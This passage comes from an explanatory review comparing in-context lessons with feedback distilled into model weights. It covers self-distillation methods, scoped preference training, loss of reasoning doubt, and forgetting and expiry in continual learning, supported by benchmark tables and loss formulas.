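The trained and prompted agents essentially tied. The trained agent's lead on OfficeBench amounts to one task out of about 86. It also learned from later rounds of corrections, so the two agents' feedback was not quite identical. The clearer difference is that the prompted agent needed someone to pick the right hints for each task. An agent given the hints for every kind of task in one prompt did worse than the trained agent.

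The results are similar for lessons that a model writes for itself. For the results in the previous section, Ye and colleagues used the lessons that had scored best on a validation set, but they also tried lessons picked at random. Accuracy on new maths problems was 75.0% without lessons, 77.6% with the random lessons in context and 79.7% after training. On Frozen Lake, the scores were 6.3%, 20.2% and 26.5%. So the trained models' lead didn't depend on choosing good lessons, though it may have come from the extra problems they practised on.

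A larger gap appears when a text contains many rules and only a few apply to each problem. Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, wrote 30 discount rules for an imaginary shop. One gives senior citizens 15% off if they spend at least $50, and another gives teachers 15% off books. The model has to work out the exact price of a new shopping basket. Their method starts from the rules and three example questions:

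1. A model picks a few rules that could apply together and writes a new question for them.
2. It then goes through all 30 rules and decides which ones the question actually needs.
3. A teacher answers the question with only those rules in its context.
4. The student learns to give the same answer with no rules in its context.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy on new baskets was 37.7% higher (in relative terms) after this training than with all 30 rules in the prompt. To test how much selecting rules mattered, Asawa and colleagues trained a second student on the same kind of generated questions but showed its teacher all the rules. With about 8,000 questions, the first student scored 36% and the second scored 30%. The first student also scored higher, 34.0% to 27.1%, when the second trained on questions drawn from the same program as the test.

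Results on other tasks and models were mixed. Training did about as well as prompting on 20,000 tokens of basketball trading regulations, but worse at translating a rare language from a grammar book. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 4.5% with the shop's rules in context and 3.4% after training.

How general the lesson is also matters, whether it is kept in context or distilled into weights. In *FailForge*, Lv, E and colleagues (2026) collected 832 software tasks that a strong model, Kimi-K2.6, had failed five times. For each task, a model read the failed attempts and the correct fix, then wrote a general lesson covering when it applies, what a correct fix must respect, common mistakes and how to investigate. A second model rejected any lesson that would let a reader reconstruct the fix. For comparison, the researchers wrote short hints specific to each task.

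With feedback in context, Kimi solved more tasks using hints than lessons when the feedback was written for the same task. When Lv and colleagues gave it feedback from a different task in the same repository, it solved more with lessons than with hints. It solved 59.3% as many tasks with these borrowed lessons as with matching lessons, but only 20.8% as many with borrowed hints as with matching hints.

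The same was true after training. Lv and colleagues took Kimi's successful new attempts, removed the lesson or hint, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on them along with Kimi's earlier successes. The hints had produced 352 solved tasks and the lessons only 218, but on repositories absent from the training data, the student scored 66.2% after training on the lesson-aided attempts and 63.8% after training on the hint-aided ones. It scored 59.6% with neither. Giving Kimi five more unaided attempts raised the student's score to 63.0%, so part of the improvement came from having more solved tasks. On a test in several programming languages, the lessons and the extra attempts both led to a first-try score of 55.7%, while the hints lowered the score to 51.7%.

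Both routes can also fail on unfamiliar tasks. Stored text doesn't help if the model never reads it, and in the agent records that *SkillCore* (2026) examines, the agent loaded a stored package of instructions and then acted in only 3.2% of cases. But when the model loads every lesson, irrelevant ones interfere with relevant ones, according to *Skill0.5* (2026). The same paper finds that training every lesson into the weights can create habits that conflict with new instructions. In one of its examples, a model trained this way had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. It failed even though its prompt contained a new lesson to switch the lamp on as soon as it got there.

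### Leaving other cases alone

Suppose a user tells a model, "Be briefer in work emails." If the remark stays in the prompt, the model can check each new request against the words "work emails". If the remark is trained into the weights instead, only the choice of training examples can convey that condition. The table shows how long the answers to three requests should be under three possible rules.

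| Request | "Be brief" | "Be brief in emails" | "Be brief in work emails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a manager about a delay | Short | Short | Short |
| Email to a grandparent | Short | Short | Usual length |
| Question about the Haitian revolution | Short | Usual length | Usual length |

If the training data contains only work emails, all three rules fit it equally well, so the loss doesn't favour the one the user meant. Adding the grandparent's email eliminates the two broader ones. The history question is still useful because the two emails would also fit "be brief except in personal emails".

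C3PO, the method that Stephan and colleagues developed, trains on all three kinds of request. For each in-scope request x, the model writes its ordinary answer y⁻ and then revises it to follow the remark, giving y⁺. Training compares the two answers using direct preference optimization (DPO):

L_DPO = −log σ( log [πθ(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [πθ(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

π₀ is the original model, πθ is the model in training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the short email and halves that of the long one, the difference inside σ becomes log 4, σ(log 4) is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

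This loss doesn't limit what happens to other requests. For those, the model's old answers become the examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the full loss is

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour.

Stephan and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2023, using 100 remarks. They wrote half the remarks, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In the table, the first score measures how much better the model follows the remark where it applies, with a maximum of 1. The second measures how much the model's behaviour changes where the remark doesn't apply, so 0 is best.

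| Method | Follows the remark | Changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Remark in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Plain context distillation | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Same, plus examples where the remark doesn't apply | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on in-scope requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

When the prompt told the model to use the remark only where it was relevant, the model followed the remark best but also misapplied it about as much as with any other method. When the model first reasoned about whether the remark applied, it misapplied the remark half as much but also followed it much less where it should have.

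C3PO best balanced following the remark on relevant requests with ignoring it elsewhere. Changing the weights wasn't enough on its own, since DPO without the protective examples misapplied the remark as much as the prompt did. Adding those examples reduced the misuse, and comparing two answers helped the model keep following the remark where it applied. When Stephan and colleagues protected out-of-scope requests more strictly, by making the model match its old probabilities for every token, it followed the remark noticeably less on in-scope requests.

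Models have improved a lot since then, but they still misapply remembered preferences. *PairPref* (2026) tests them on pairs of questions where a remembered preference should affect one answer and not the other. On multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 5 used the preference in 76.4% of the cases where it should have and 11.5% of those where it shouldn't. When it wrote its own answers, it used the preference for both questions in 88.7% of the pairs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 71.0%.

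A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without being relevant, lowered Opus 5's misuse on multiple-choice questions from 11.5% to 3.6%. But seven of the eight models also used preferences less often when they were relevant, the same trade-off that Stephan and colleagues found. The prompt had less effect on free-form answers.

Later work found that training can teach a model a broader rule than its developers intended. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), a model trained to flag harmful requests about cybersecurity began to flag harmful requests in general, even though its instructions mentioned only cybersecurity. After similar training, a model asked whether the user was French repeatedly answered yes when the request was harmful. It had answered correctly before training, so the training had overridden the condition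 stated in the prompt. Adding general examples of following instructions to the training data largely corrected the overly broad flagging.

Training on a narrow set of examples can have much broader effects on a model. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier experiments, though not ones that used critiques, in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it act as if it lived in the 19th century.

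C3PO and the method from Asawa and colleagues both deal with this by having a model decide where each lesson applies before training starts. The *PairPref* results suggest why that helps, since the models were far better at choosing between given answers than at leaving an irrelevant preference out of answers they wrote themselves. But sorting cases in advance can't recover a condition the user never stated, as with "Don't include n".

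## What else changes in a model when feedback is distilled into it?

Distillation trains the student to match every difference that the hidden text makes to the teacher's predictions. This includes what the feedback was meant to teach, but also changes in how the teacher answers. For example, a teacher that has seen the right answer may write less, check less and sound more certain, and the student learns to do the same.

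### Learning the teacher's confidence

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured this change of manner in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a thinking model, which writes out long reasoning before its final answer. They chose 100 maths problems that the model solved in at most half of its attempts and varied what its context contained besides the problem. They counted uses of ten words that often mark doubt, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

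| In the context besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A correct solution with all its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The more the context revealed, the shorter and more confident the answers became. They contained fewer words of doubt partly because they were shorter, but the rate of such words also fell, from about 14 to 5 per 1,000 tokens.

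Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model in two separate runs, each on 800 of its own correct answers. The model had written the answers unaided for one run and with the full solution in its context for the other. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved after fine-tuning, with no solution in its context. AIME and AMC are American maths competitions, and AIME is harder.

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
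|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written unaided | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Both sets contained only correct answers, so wrong training answers can't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues argue that the short answers work only for a model that already has the solution. A model working alone often starts with a wrong approach and reconsiders at a "wait" or "maybe". A student that has learned to leave out these steps continues with its first approach.

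Training on the student's own answers had a similar effect. With the full solution in the teacher's context, SDPO lowered the same model's AIME 2024 score by about 40% in relative terms, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0. One AIME problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as three-digit numbers, add up to 999 and the columns, read as two-digit numbers, add up to 99. The SDPO-trained model worked out that the digits in each column must sum to 9 and those in the top row to 8. It then counted ten options per column, left out the condition on the top row and answered 1,000. The GRPO-trained model kept questioning its steps and reached the correct answer, 45.

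The teacher's and student's predictions differed most where the student began to express doubt. At some occurrences of "Hmm", the KL divergence between them averaged 6.8 times its usual value, so training discouraged these words especially strongly. After SDPO, the student's next-token probabilities were also more concentrated on a few options, so its predictions had become more certain along with its wording.

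Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty helped only a little. Its answers grew from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens, still far short of 13,054, and the trained student still lost much of its accuracy. Hübotter and colleagues had found that a slowly moving teacher worked about as well as a frozen one, but here moving the teacher even 5% of the way towards the student after each update made things worse, shortening the answers further. As the student became more confident, so did the teacher, which then trained the student to be more confident still.

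### Does the loss of doubt cause the drop?

The two fine-tuning sets differed in length as well as in doubt, averaging about 2,000 and 12,000 tokens. The student may therefore have done worse because it learned to write less reasoning. Kim and colleagues tested the role of doubt more directly by adding a penalty to GRPO. Whenever the model wrote one of the ten words, they set that token's advantage to −0.5 or lower, even if the answer was correct. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though by less than under SDPO. Kim and colleagues suggest the drop was smaller because a model can express doubt in many other ways, such as "I'm not entirely sure".

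This is evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the damage, but the penalty also interferes with learning from correct answers, which contain these words too. Penalizing ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would show how much of the drop comes from that interference.

An earlier paper by much of the same team, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), removed the solution altogether. The researchers told each model to solve problems "without expressing uncertainty or doubt", then fine-tuned it on 800 of its own correct answers. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B fell from 50.0% to 30.0% and the 32B version from 80.0% to 43.3%. Three Qwen models that started below 17% also got worse.

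Each of these scores covers only 30 problems. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of self-distillation for maths, Robert and Qader (2026) warn that one problem shifts an AIME score by more than three points and that scores from two random seeds can differ by as much as fifteen. The falls of 20 and 37 points are larger than that, and all five models moved in the same direction. A confident manner can therefore lower scores even when the teacher has seen no solution.

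### Why the same training helps in chemistry

SDPO also shortened answers in Hübotter and colleagues' chemistry and programming experiments, but it raised accuracy there. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions come from the same six. The programming set has 131 problems, used for both training and testing. The maths set has about 14,000 training problems, and the test problems are different. A model that has practised six procedures rarely needs to stop and reconsider, so it can drop its expressions of doubt with little loss of accuracy.

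To test this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 maths problems. With 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, the shorter answers began to limit its training score. GRPO's answers grew longer as the problems became more varied.

On new competition problems, however, SDPO did the most damage when it had trained on the fewest problems. A narrow training set therefore hides the harm, because a test on the same kinds of problem doesn't require the habits the model has lost. But SDPO doesn't always hurt performance on new maths problems. After training on the full maths set, the same model's score rose from 67% to 73% on AMC 2023, with answers about half as long, but fell from 25% to 23% on the harder AIME 2024.

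### Critiques that follow the student's own steps

A worked solution differs from the student's answer in many ways unrelated to the mistake. If the reference solution to the running example uses a loop and different variable names, the teacher will assign low probability to most of the student's function, including the correct parts, and SDPO will make the student less likely to write any of it.

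Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, wrote the feedback to avoid this. Their student, Qwen3-1.7B, solves a maths problem in numbered steps. A larger model, QwQ-32B, compares the answer with a reference solution and writes a critique in three parts:

1. It copies the student's correct steps word for word, up to the first mistake.
2. It replaces the faulty step with a correct one in the student's notation, without quoting the mistake.
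3. It continues from there to the final answer.

The critique then goes into the self-teacher's context, as in SDPO. For the remark about n, the critique would reproduce the function up to `range(1, n` and then close the bracket.

Kara and Ersoy plotted the advantage of each token in sample answers. When the student's answer was entirely correct, the reference solution still produced negative advantages almost throughout, while the aligned critique produced positive ones. When the answer contained an error, the aligned critique gave sharply negative advantages just after the faulty step and positive ones before it.

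The critic had to copy out the correct steps. When it wrote only "This step is correct", the teacher drifted towards other phrasings and the advantages turned negative again. When the critic quoted a faulty step before correcting it, the teacher tended to repeat the mistake, which training would then have reinforced. Kara and Ersoy suggest that both effects come from language models' well-known tendency to continue a passage the way it continued earlier in the context. This could also explain why the teacher used by Hübotter and colleagues got worse when the student's attempt was added to the context.

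The table shows results on 30 new problems with 12 attempts at each.

| Training | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct | At least one attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Self-distillation, reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Self-distillation, aligned critique | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

The aligned critique beat the reference solution by 5.27 points in average accuracy and GRPO by 16.11. The lead over the reference solution is uncertain because it amounts to one problem in the last column, and because Kara and Ersoy picked the best saved version of each model separately for every score, using the same 30 problems used for scoring. They also trained on only 282 problems from one dataset. The token plots support the explanation more strongly than the scores support the size of the lead.

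The critic reads the reference solution before writing the aligned critique, which ends with the right answer. The teacher in this experiment therefore has about as much information as one that reads the reference solution, but in a form that changes fewer of its predictions. When the student ran out of space before finishing, the critic sometimes had to write a whole new solution, and the advantages then looked much like those from a reference solution.

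### Does the harm come from distillation or from what the teacher sees?

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of this in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers with different teachers. Scores are averages over three sets of 30 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Teacher | In the teacher's context | Student's accuracy |
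|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Problem only | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Problem and solution | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Problem and solution | 30.8% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the larger teacher could see the solution. Letting it see the solution turned a small gain into a loss, so distillation alone doesn't explain the harm. The short training length doesn't explain it either, because all three runs cut the student's training answers off at 4,096 tokens. One plot shows how seeing the solution affected the teacher's judgments. In an attempt that ended correctly, the student had written "but" to question its own reasoning, and the teacher that could see the solution penalized that word with an advantage of −12.7.

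The loss appeared only when the models were allowed long answers. Kaur and colleagues trained larger thinking models with a solution in the self-teacher's context, then tested them with different limits on answer length. The trained models did about as well as the originals or better with limits of up to 8,000 tokens, but the same or worse with limits of 32,000 or more. A developer who tested only short answers could mistake the training for an improvement. The teacher could answer briefly without this problem because it had the solution to rely on, but the student learned to answer briefly without having the solution.

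When the teacher had only the final answer in its context, the student stayed closer to its original accuracy at long lengths but gained less at short ones. Turning off the student's thinking mode during training avoided nearly all of the accuracy loss in Qwen3-4B. With thinking turned back on for the test, the model scored 59.0%, compared with 59.1% before training and 53.2% after training with thinking on.

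Robert and Qader conclude that the harm comes from the kind of information the teacher receives. Their rule is that hidden information helps if the student could work it out itself when answering alone. They rank the final answer and full solutions as the riskiest, plans and hints as safer, and error feedback among the safest. They admit that the ranking has only partial support. It also fits the previous result poorly, since the final answer did less damage than a full solution. They know of no experiment that compares all these kinds of information in self-distillation on the same models and tests.

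The amount of information can't be the whole explanation either. The instruction to avoid doubt revealed nothing about the solution but still did harm, while the aligned critique revealed the answer and did better than the reference solution. Both results would make sense if the effect depends on how much the text changes the teacher's way of reasoning, beyond correcting the mistake.

Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, use this idea to separate the two kinds of change. Their group includes several of SDPO's developers. They use two self-teachers, one shown a correct solution and the other an incorrect one. Both become more confident, but only the first has reason to prefer correct steps. The advantage of a token is

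A(token) = ½ log [P(token | correct solution) / P(token | incorrect solution)].

Suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.10 and both teachers give it 0.02 (the numbers are invented). Ordinary SDPO assigns the token an advantage of log(0.02/0.10), or −1.61. With the new formula, the two teachers' probabilities cancel and the advantage is zero. If a faulty token has a probability of 0.2 under the first teacher and 0.8 under the second, its advantage is −0.69, so training still discourages it.

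On competition maths, ordinary self-distillation improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the training problems but left it roughly unchanged on new ones, while the version with two teachers improved both. Simply reversing the sign of SDPO's advantages, to push the student away from a confident teacher, made answers grow until they hit the length limit, and accuracy collapsed.

On a puzzle that involves grouping anagrams, ordinary self-distillation also shortened the model's answers, but this time accuracy on new puzzles improved. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' account of chemistry, because every puzzle requires the same procedure.

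On the same puzzle, Baumann and colleagues used two teachers and varied the form of the correct solution. When the solution was one of the model's own attempts with the reasoning included, the student's reasoning grew from about 6,000 tokens to 12,800. When they removed the reasoning from the solutions, the student's reasoning shrank to about 1,200 tokens. In the first table of this section, removing the reasoning had the opposite effect and made the model write more, because it had more left to work out. A text can therefore affect how the student writes both by revealing information and by serving as an example to imitate.

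Most feedback reveals less than a worked solution. "Don't include n", for example, addresses only one fault in a function. Kaur and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes programming tools, trained its Composer 2.5 model by putting short hints in the teacher's context, which may avoid much of the problem. But the experiments on thinking models used solutions or answers, and Kara and Ersoy tested critiques on a student with thinking turned off and answers limited to 2,048 tokens. How much an ordinary critique suppresses doubt in a model that reasons at length is still unknown.

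### Putting the original text back

A model can also become less accurate when a lesson it was trained on appears again in its context. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, used the method of Ye and colleagues to distil instructions, game advice and general guidance on solving maths problems into small models. In 8 of 14 setups, putting the original text back in the trained model's context lowered accuracy and turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

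Before distillation, Llama-3.2-3B answered 60.0% of medical questions correctly without an instruction in its context and 73.2% with one. After distillation, it answered 74.8% correctly without the instruction, but only 65.3% with it.

The loss shows why this can happen. If x is the request and c the text, training minimizes

KL(student(· | x) ‖ teacher(· | x, c)).

This formula doesn't include the student's predictions with c in its context. Training changes them anyway, because the same weights produce the student's answers with and without c. In the running example, distillation lowers the plus sign's probability to 0.2 when the remark is absent. If someone then repeats the remark, the model might behave the same way, or it might apply the correction twice and write `range(1, n - 1)`, and the loss would be the same in either case.

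Putting the text back in context can also add to what the model has learned. *Prompt Baking* (2024), an earlier paper on training prompts into weights, found that on some tests a trained model given the prompt again did better than the original model given the same prompt.

Wang and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

β KL(stopgrad[student(· | x)] ‖ student(· | x, c)).

The term penalizes the student for changing its predictions when the text is put back in context. Because of the "stopgrad", it changes only the predictions made with the text. Its weight β was 0.5 in most setups. The method reuses answers the student has already written and only has to score them once more with the text in context. The table shows accuracy on medical questions and the share of games won.

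| Task and student | Distilled, no text | Distilled, text back | Added term, no text | Added term, text back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.8% | 65.3% | 74.7% | 75.3% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 51.8% | 40.6% | 51.3% | 50.5% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-1.7B | 51.0% | 32.8% | 52.6% | 53.6% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 73.4% | 86.5% | 74.5% | 70.1% |

Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model that was right without the text became wrong with it. The added term lowered this rate in 12 of 14 setups, and the average drop across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. The rate overstates the harm in the games and maths problems, where the model's tokens are sampled at random and a second attempt can fail even with the same context. The medical questions don't have this problem because the model always chose its most probable token. Each setup had only one training run, so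 the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The added term can remove the benefit of having the text in context, as it did on Frozen Lake (last row). The student there hadn't fully learned the advice and still won more games with the text than without it. The term trained it to behave as if the text were absent, and it then won slightly less often with the text than without it.

In practice, prompts are likely to repeat lessons a model has already learned. A company might train a model on its playbook but leave the playbook in the prompt because it also contains newer lessons, or a user might repeat an earlier correction. In the medical example, deleting the instruction would have raised accuracy by 9.5 points, while in Frozen Lake, without the added term, deleting the advice would have lowered the win rate by 13.1 points. Developers therefore need to test a distilled model with and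 without the text before deciding whether to keep it in the prompt.

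## Which lasts longer, and which is easier to correct or undo?

A written note such as "Don't include n" doesn't change over time, but it affects an answer only if it is in the model's context. A lesson trained into the weights doesn't have to be in the context, but later training can weaken it. Developers also have to correct a wrong lesson differently in each case.

### How stored text gets lost

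Feedback saved from a conversation can still fail to reach the model. A rewrite of the saved notes may drop it, as in the context collapse that Zhang and colleagues observed, or the search for relevant notes may miss it.

Notes can also crowd each other out. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *LifelongAgentBench* that giving agents their past experience as text had limited benefits, because much of it was irrelevant to the new task and the context could hold only so much. Larger contexts solve only part of this problem. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, cite a finding that models with room for 128,000 tokens use only about 20,000 effectively.

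In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a months-old summary can override newer evidence because it matches the search more strongly. Condensing notes can also remove the exact date or identifier needed for a later action.

### Moving a prompt to another model

Text can remain useful after the model it was written for is replaced. Agrawal and colleagues had GEPA write prompts using only Qwen3-8B, then gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from a different company. The table compares GPT-4.1 Mini's scores with those prompts to its scores with prompts that GEPA wrote using GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

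| Benchmark | Starting prompts | Written with Qwen3-8B | Written with GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions spanning several articles) | 38.0 | 65.7 | 69.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| HoVer (fact checking) | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 78.6 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 49.3 | 52.7 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
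| Average | 53.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |

The borrowed prompts raised the average by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 for the prompts written with GPT-4.1 Mini, so about three quarters of the gain carried over. They also scored higher than the prompts TextGrad produced with GPT-4.1 Mini, which averaged 59.1. But HotpotQA accounts for half of the improvement, and on the two maths tests only a third or less of the gain carried over. This is probably because a HotpotQA prompt mostly describes the task, such as which missing documents to search for, and the task is the same for every model. A maths prompt may do more to correct one model's tendencies.

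The prompts here moved from a weaker model to a stronger one. Moving them the other way may work less well, since Ye and colleagues found that lessons written by Qwen3-8B could make smaller models worse at maths.

Developers can't copy a trained lesson from one model to another. The changes that training made to Qwen3-8B's weights only work with the rest of its weights, so a replacement model has to be trained on the original feedback. This is a reason to keep the text even after distilling it.

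### What training does to earlier abilities

Training a model on something new can damage what it learned earlier, because both depend on the same weights. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting, and Ding and colleagues trace the idea to a 1989 study of small neural networks.

Hübotter and colleagues checked for this after their programming experiment with Qwen3-8B, using four tests unrelated to the training problems.

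| Test | Before training | SDPO | GRPO | Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 12.3 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 8.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 62.9 | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| Average | 43.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 41.4 |

SDPO learned the most about the programming problems and lost the least elsewhere, although its lead over GRPO is only 0.6 points. The losses behind the averages were uneven. Knowledge barely changed, but the creative writing score fell by a relative 19% with SDPO and 35% with fine-tuning.

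Hübotter and colleagues attribute SDPO's smaller losses to training on the student's own answers. But the fine-tuned model also had no access to the teacher's probabilities for each token, which may explain part of the difference. Zuin and colleagues varied these factors separately and found that the source of the answers made almost no difference to forgetting.

The training data also affects whether a model loses other skills. When Kleine Buening and colleagues applied SDPO to user conversations, the same model improved on all four tests. A model trained only on programming is at greater risk of losing its skill at creative writing than one trained on many kinds of request.

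### Fifty lessons in a row

Hübotter and colleagues' test measures damage to old abilities, but not whether a new lesson survives later training. *Cortex* tests this by training one model on 50 facts in succession. Its method handles each new fact as follows:

1. With the fact in its context, the model writes questions that the fact would help to answer, and answers them.
2. Training adds a small set of new weights so that the model gives the same answers without the fact. The existing weights stay fixed, including those added for earlier facts.
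3. To protect earlier facts, the method keeps the old questions but discards the old texts. The model answers those questions just before each update, and training includes the answers.

Keeping the old weights fixed doesn't fully protect an earlier lesson, because the new weights also affect the answers to old questions. Repeating the old questions during later training trains the model to keep those answers the same.

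On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the better version of the method had an average retained gain of 91.3% immediately after each edit. This score combines how well the model states the new fact, answers a rephrased question about it and draws a further conclusion from it. After all 50 edits, the retained gain was still 88.9%, and the model kept 99.8% of its original performance on other tests. Of two earlier editing methods, WISE fell from 52.0% to 28.0% and ROME finished at 28.5%.

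Lessons can therefore survive many later updates if the training method protects them. But the researchers tested facts rather than critiques, and they chose 50 that were compatible with each other. No edit had to replace an earlier one, so the result doesn't show how well the method would correct a mistake.

A distilled lesson can also last while the model loses much of its other ability. In a separate experiment, *Cortex* distilled summaries of successful strategies and common mistakes in ALFWorld, the simulated household, into GPT-OSS-20B. The two versions of the method retained 97% and 101% of the summaries' benefit, but one kept 95% of the model's performance on general tests and the other kept only 23%.

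### Facts and lasting goals

In *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep track of characters and events throughout *Hamlet* and a set of invented scripts. Methods that kept the story as text did significantly better than methods that changed the weights. All the models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4 Turbo, had trouble with forgetting as the interactions grew longer.

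*Cortex* retained facts much better than older editing methods, which suggests that the gap may since have narrowed. Fan and colleagues' test also mainly rewards remembering what happened, while feedback more often concerns how to behave from now on. A study that tested both found that the approach that did better on one did worse on the other.

Han (2026), in *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access*, simulated users who each produced 200 events. Some events expressed a lasting goal, while others were factual notes, distractions, temporary requests for the opposite or events from a similar user. Han compared three ways of using them:

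- Search stores every event as text and puts the three most similar to the current question in the context.
- Full training updates an adapter, a small set of add-on weights, on every event.
- Selective training updates the adapter only on events that are both surprising to the model and related to the user's goals. This led to two or three updates per user.

The table shows how often the model chose the right continuation of a text, where guessing gives 50%. For the last column, Han cleared the context but left the stored events available to search.

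| Model and method | Recent facts | Old facts | Goal | Goal after clearing the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, search | 97.3% | 66.0% | 39.6% | 39.4% |
| TinyLlama, full training | 68.5% | 29.4% | 62.3% | 57.5% |
| TinyLlama, selective training | 48.3% | 56.5% | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2, search | 95.6% | 73.3% | 39.8% | 39.4% |
| GPT-2, full training | 73.3% | 33.0% | 64.2% | 65.0% |
| GPT-2, selective training | 46.3% | 55.8% | 90.4% | 90.0% |

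Search was best for facts, and selective training was best for goals. A question about a fact usually resembles the note that contains the answer, so search can find it. But a goal should affect many situations that don't resemble the one where the user expressed it. Search scored below 50% on goals, possibly because it fetched temporary requests for the opposite.

The result favours training over searching for notes, but not necessarily over all uses of text. Choosing which events to train on requires knowing the user's goals, and a developer who knows those goals could also put them in every prompt, as Claude Code does with its instruction files. GPT-2 and TinyLlama are also very small and make poor use of text in context.

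The strength of each training update mattered as much as the choice of events to train on. With five training steps per update, Mistral-7B scored 36.2% on goals after training on the selected events and 68.8% after training on the same number of random ones. Reducing the updates to two steps raised the score with selected events to 79.6%. Five steps had worked well for GPT-2, so developers have to find the right strength for each model.

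### Lessons that should expire

Some feedback is meant to be temporary. A user who asks for short answers during a busy week may want the usual length again on Monday. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, point out that research on continual training has mostly tried to make models remember everything. They simulated users over two to four years and asked models about each fact both while it was valid and after it had expired, when the right answer was "Unknown". The model trained with the best standard method recalled 82% of valid facts but never recognized that a fact had expired.

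Their own system stores each fact in two of an adapter's 32 columns of weights and makes the columns fade. After Δt days, it multiplies a column by

exp(−Δt/τ),

where τ sets how long the fact should last. A small controller decides whether to store each fact, how strongly to train on it and which τ to use. With τ = 25, a column keeps 37% of its strength after 25 days and 14% after 50. With τ = 20,000, it keeps 83% after ten years. A second adapter learns to answer "Unknown" when the stored trace is empty or weak.

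The system recalled 68% of valid facts and recognized 59% of expired ones. Its average score across different kinds of fact was 56%, compared with 50% for a system that managed its memories as text and 42% for the best standard training method. Two facts can interfere if they share a column, because the newer fact's τ replaces the older one's. If the system assigned columns at random, about 12% of pairs would share at least one. The main experiments used fixed sentence templates with placeholders such as "FRUIT_4", which are much simpler than most feedback.

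Other studies confirm that updating is hard. Han's selectively trained model avoided outdated information in 95 of 222 cases and the untrained model did so in 91, a difference small enough to be chance. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that distillation accumulates knowledge stably but has difficulty replacing outdated facts. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* used tests that include updating old beliefs, and found systematic failures in both text retrieval and training. A developer can at least delete an outdated line of text or give it an expiry date, although software has to enforce the date.

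### Is a stored note learning?

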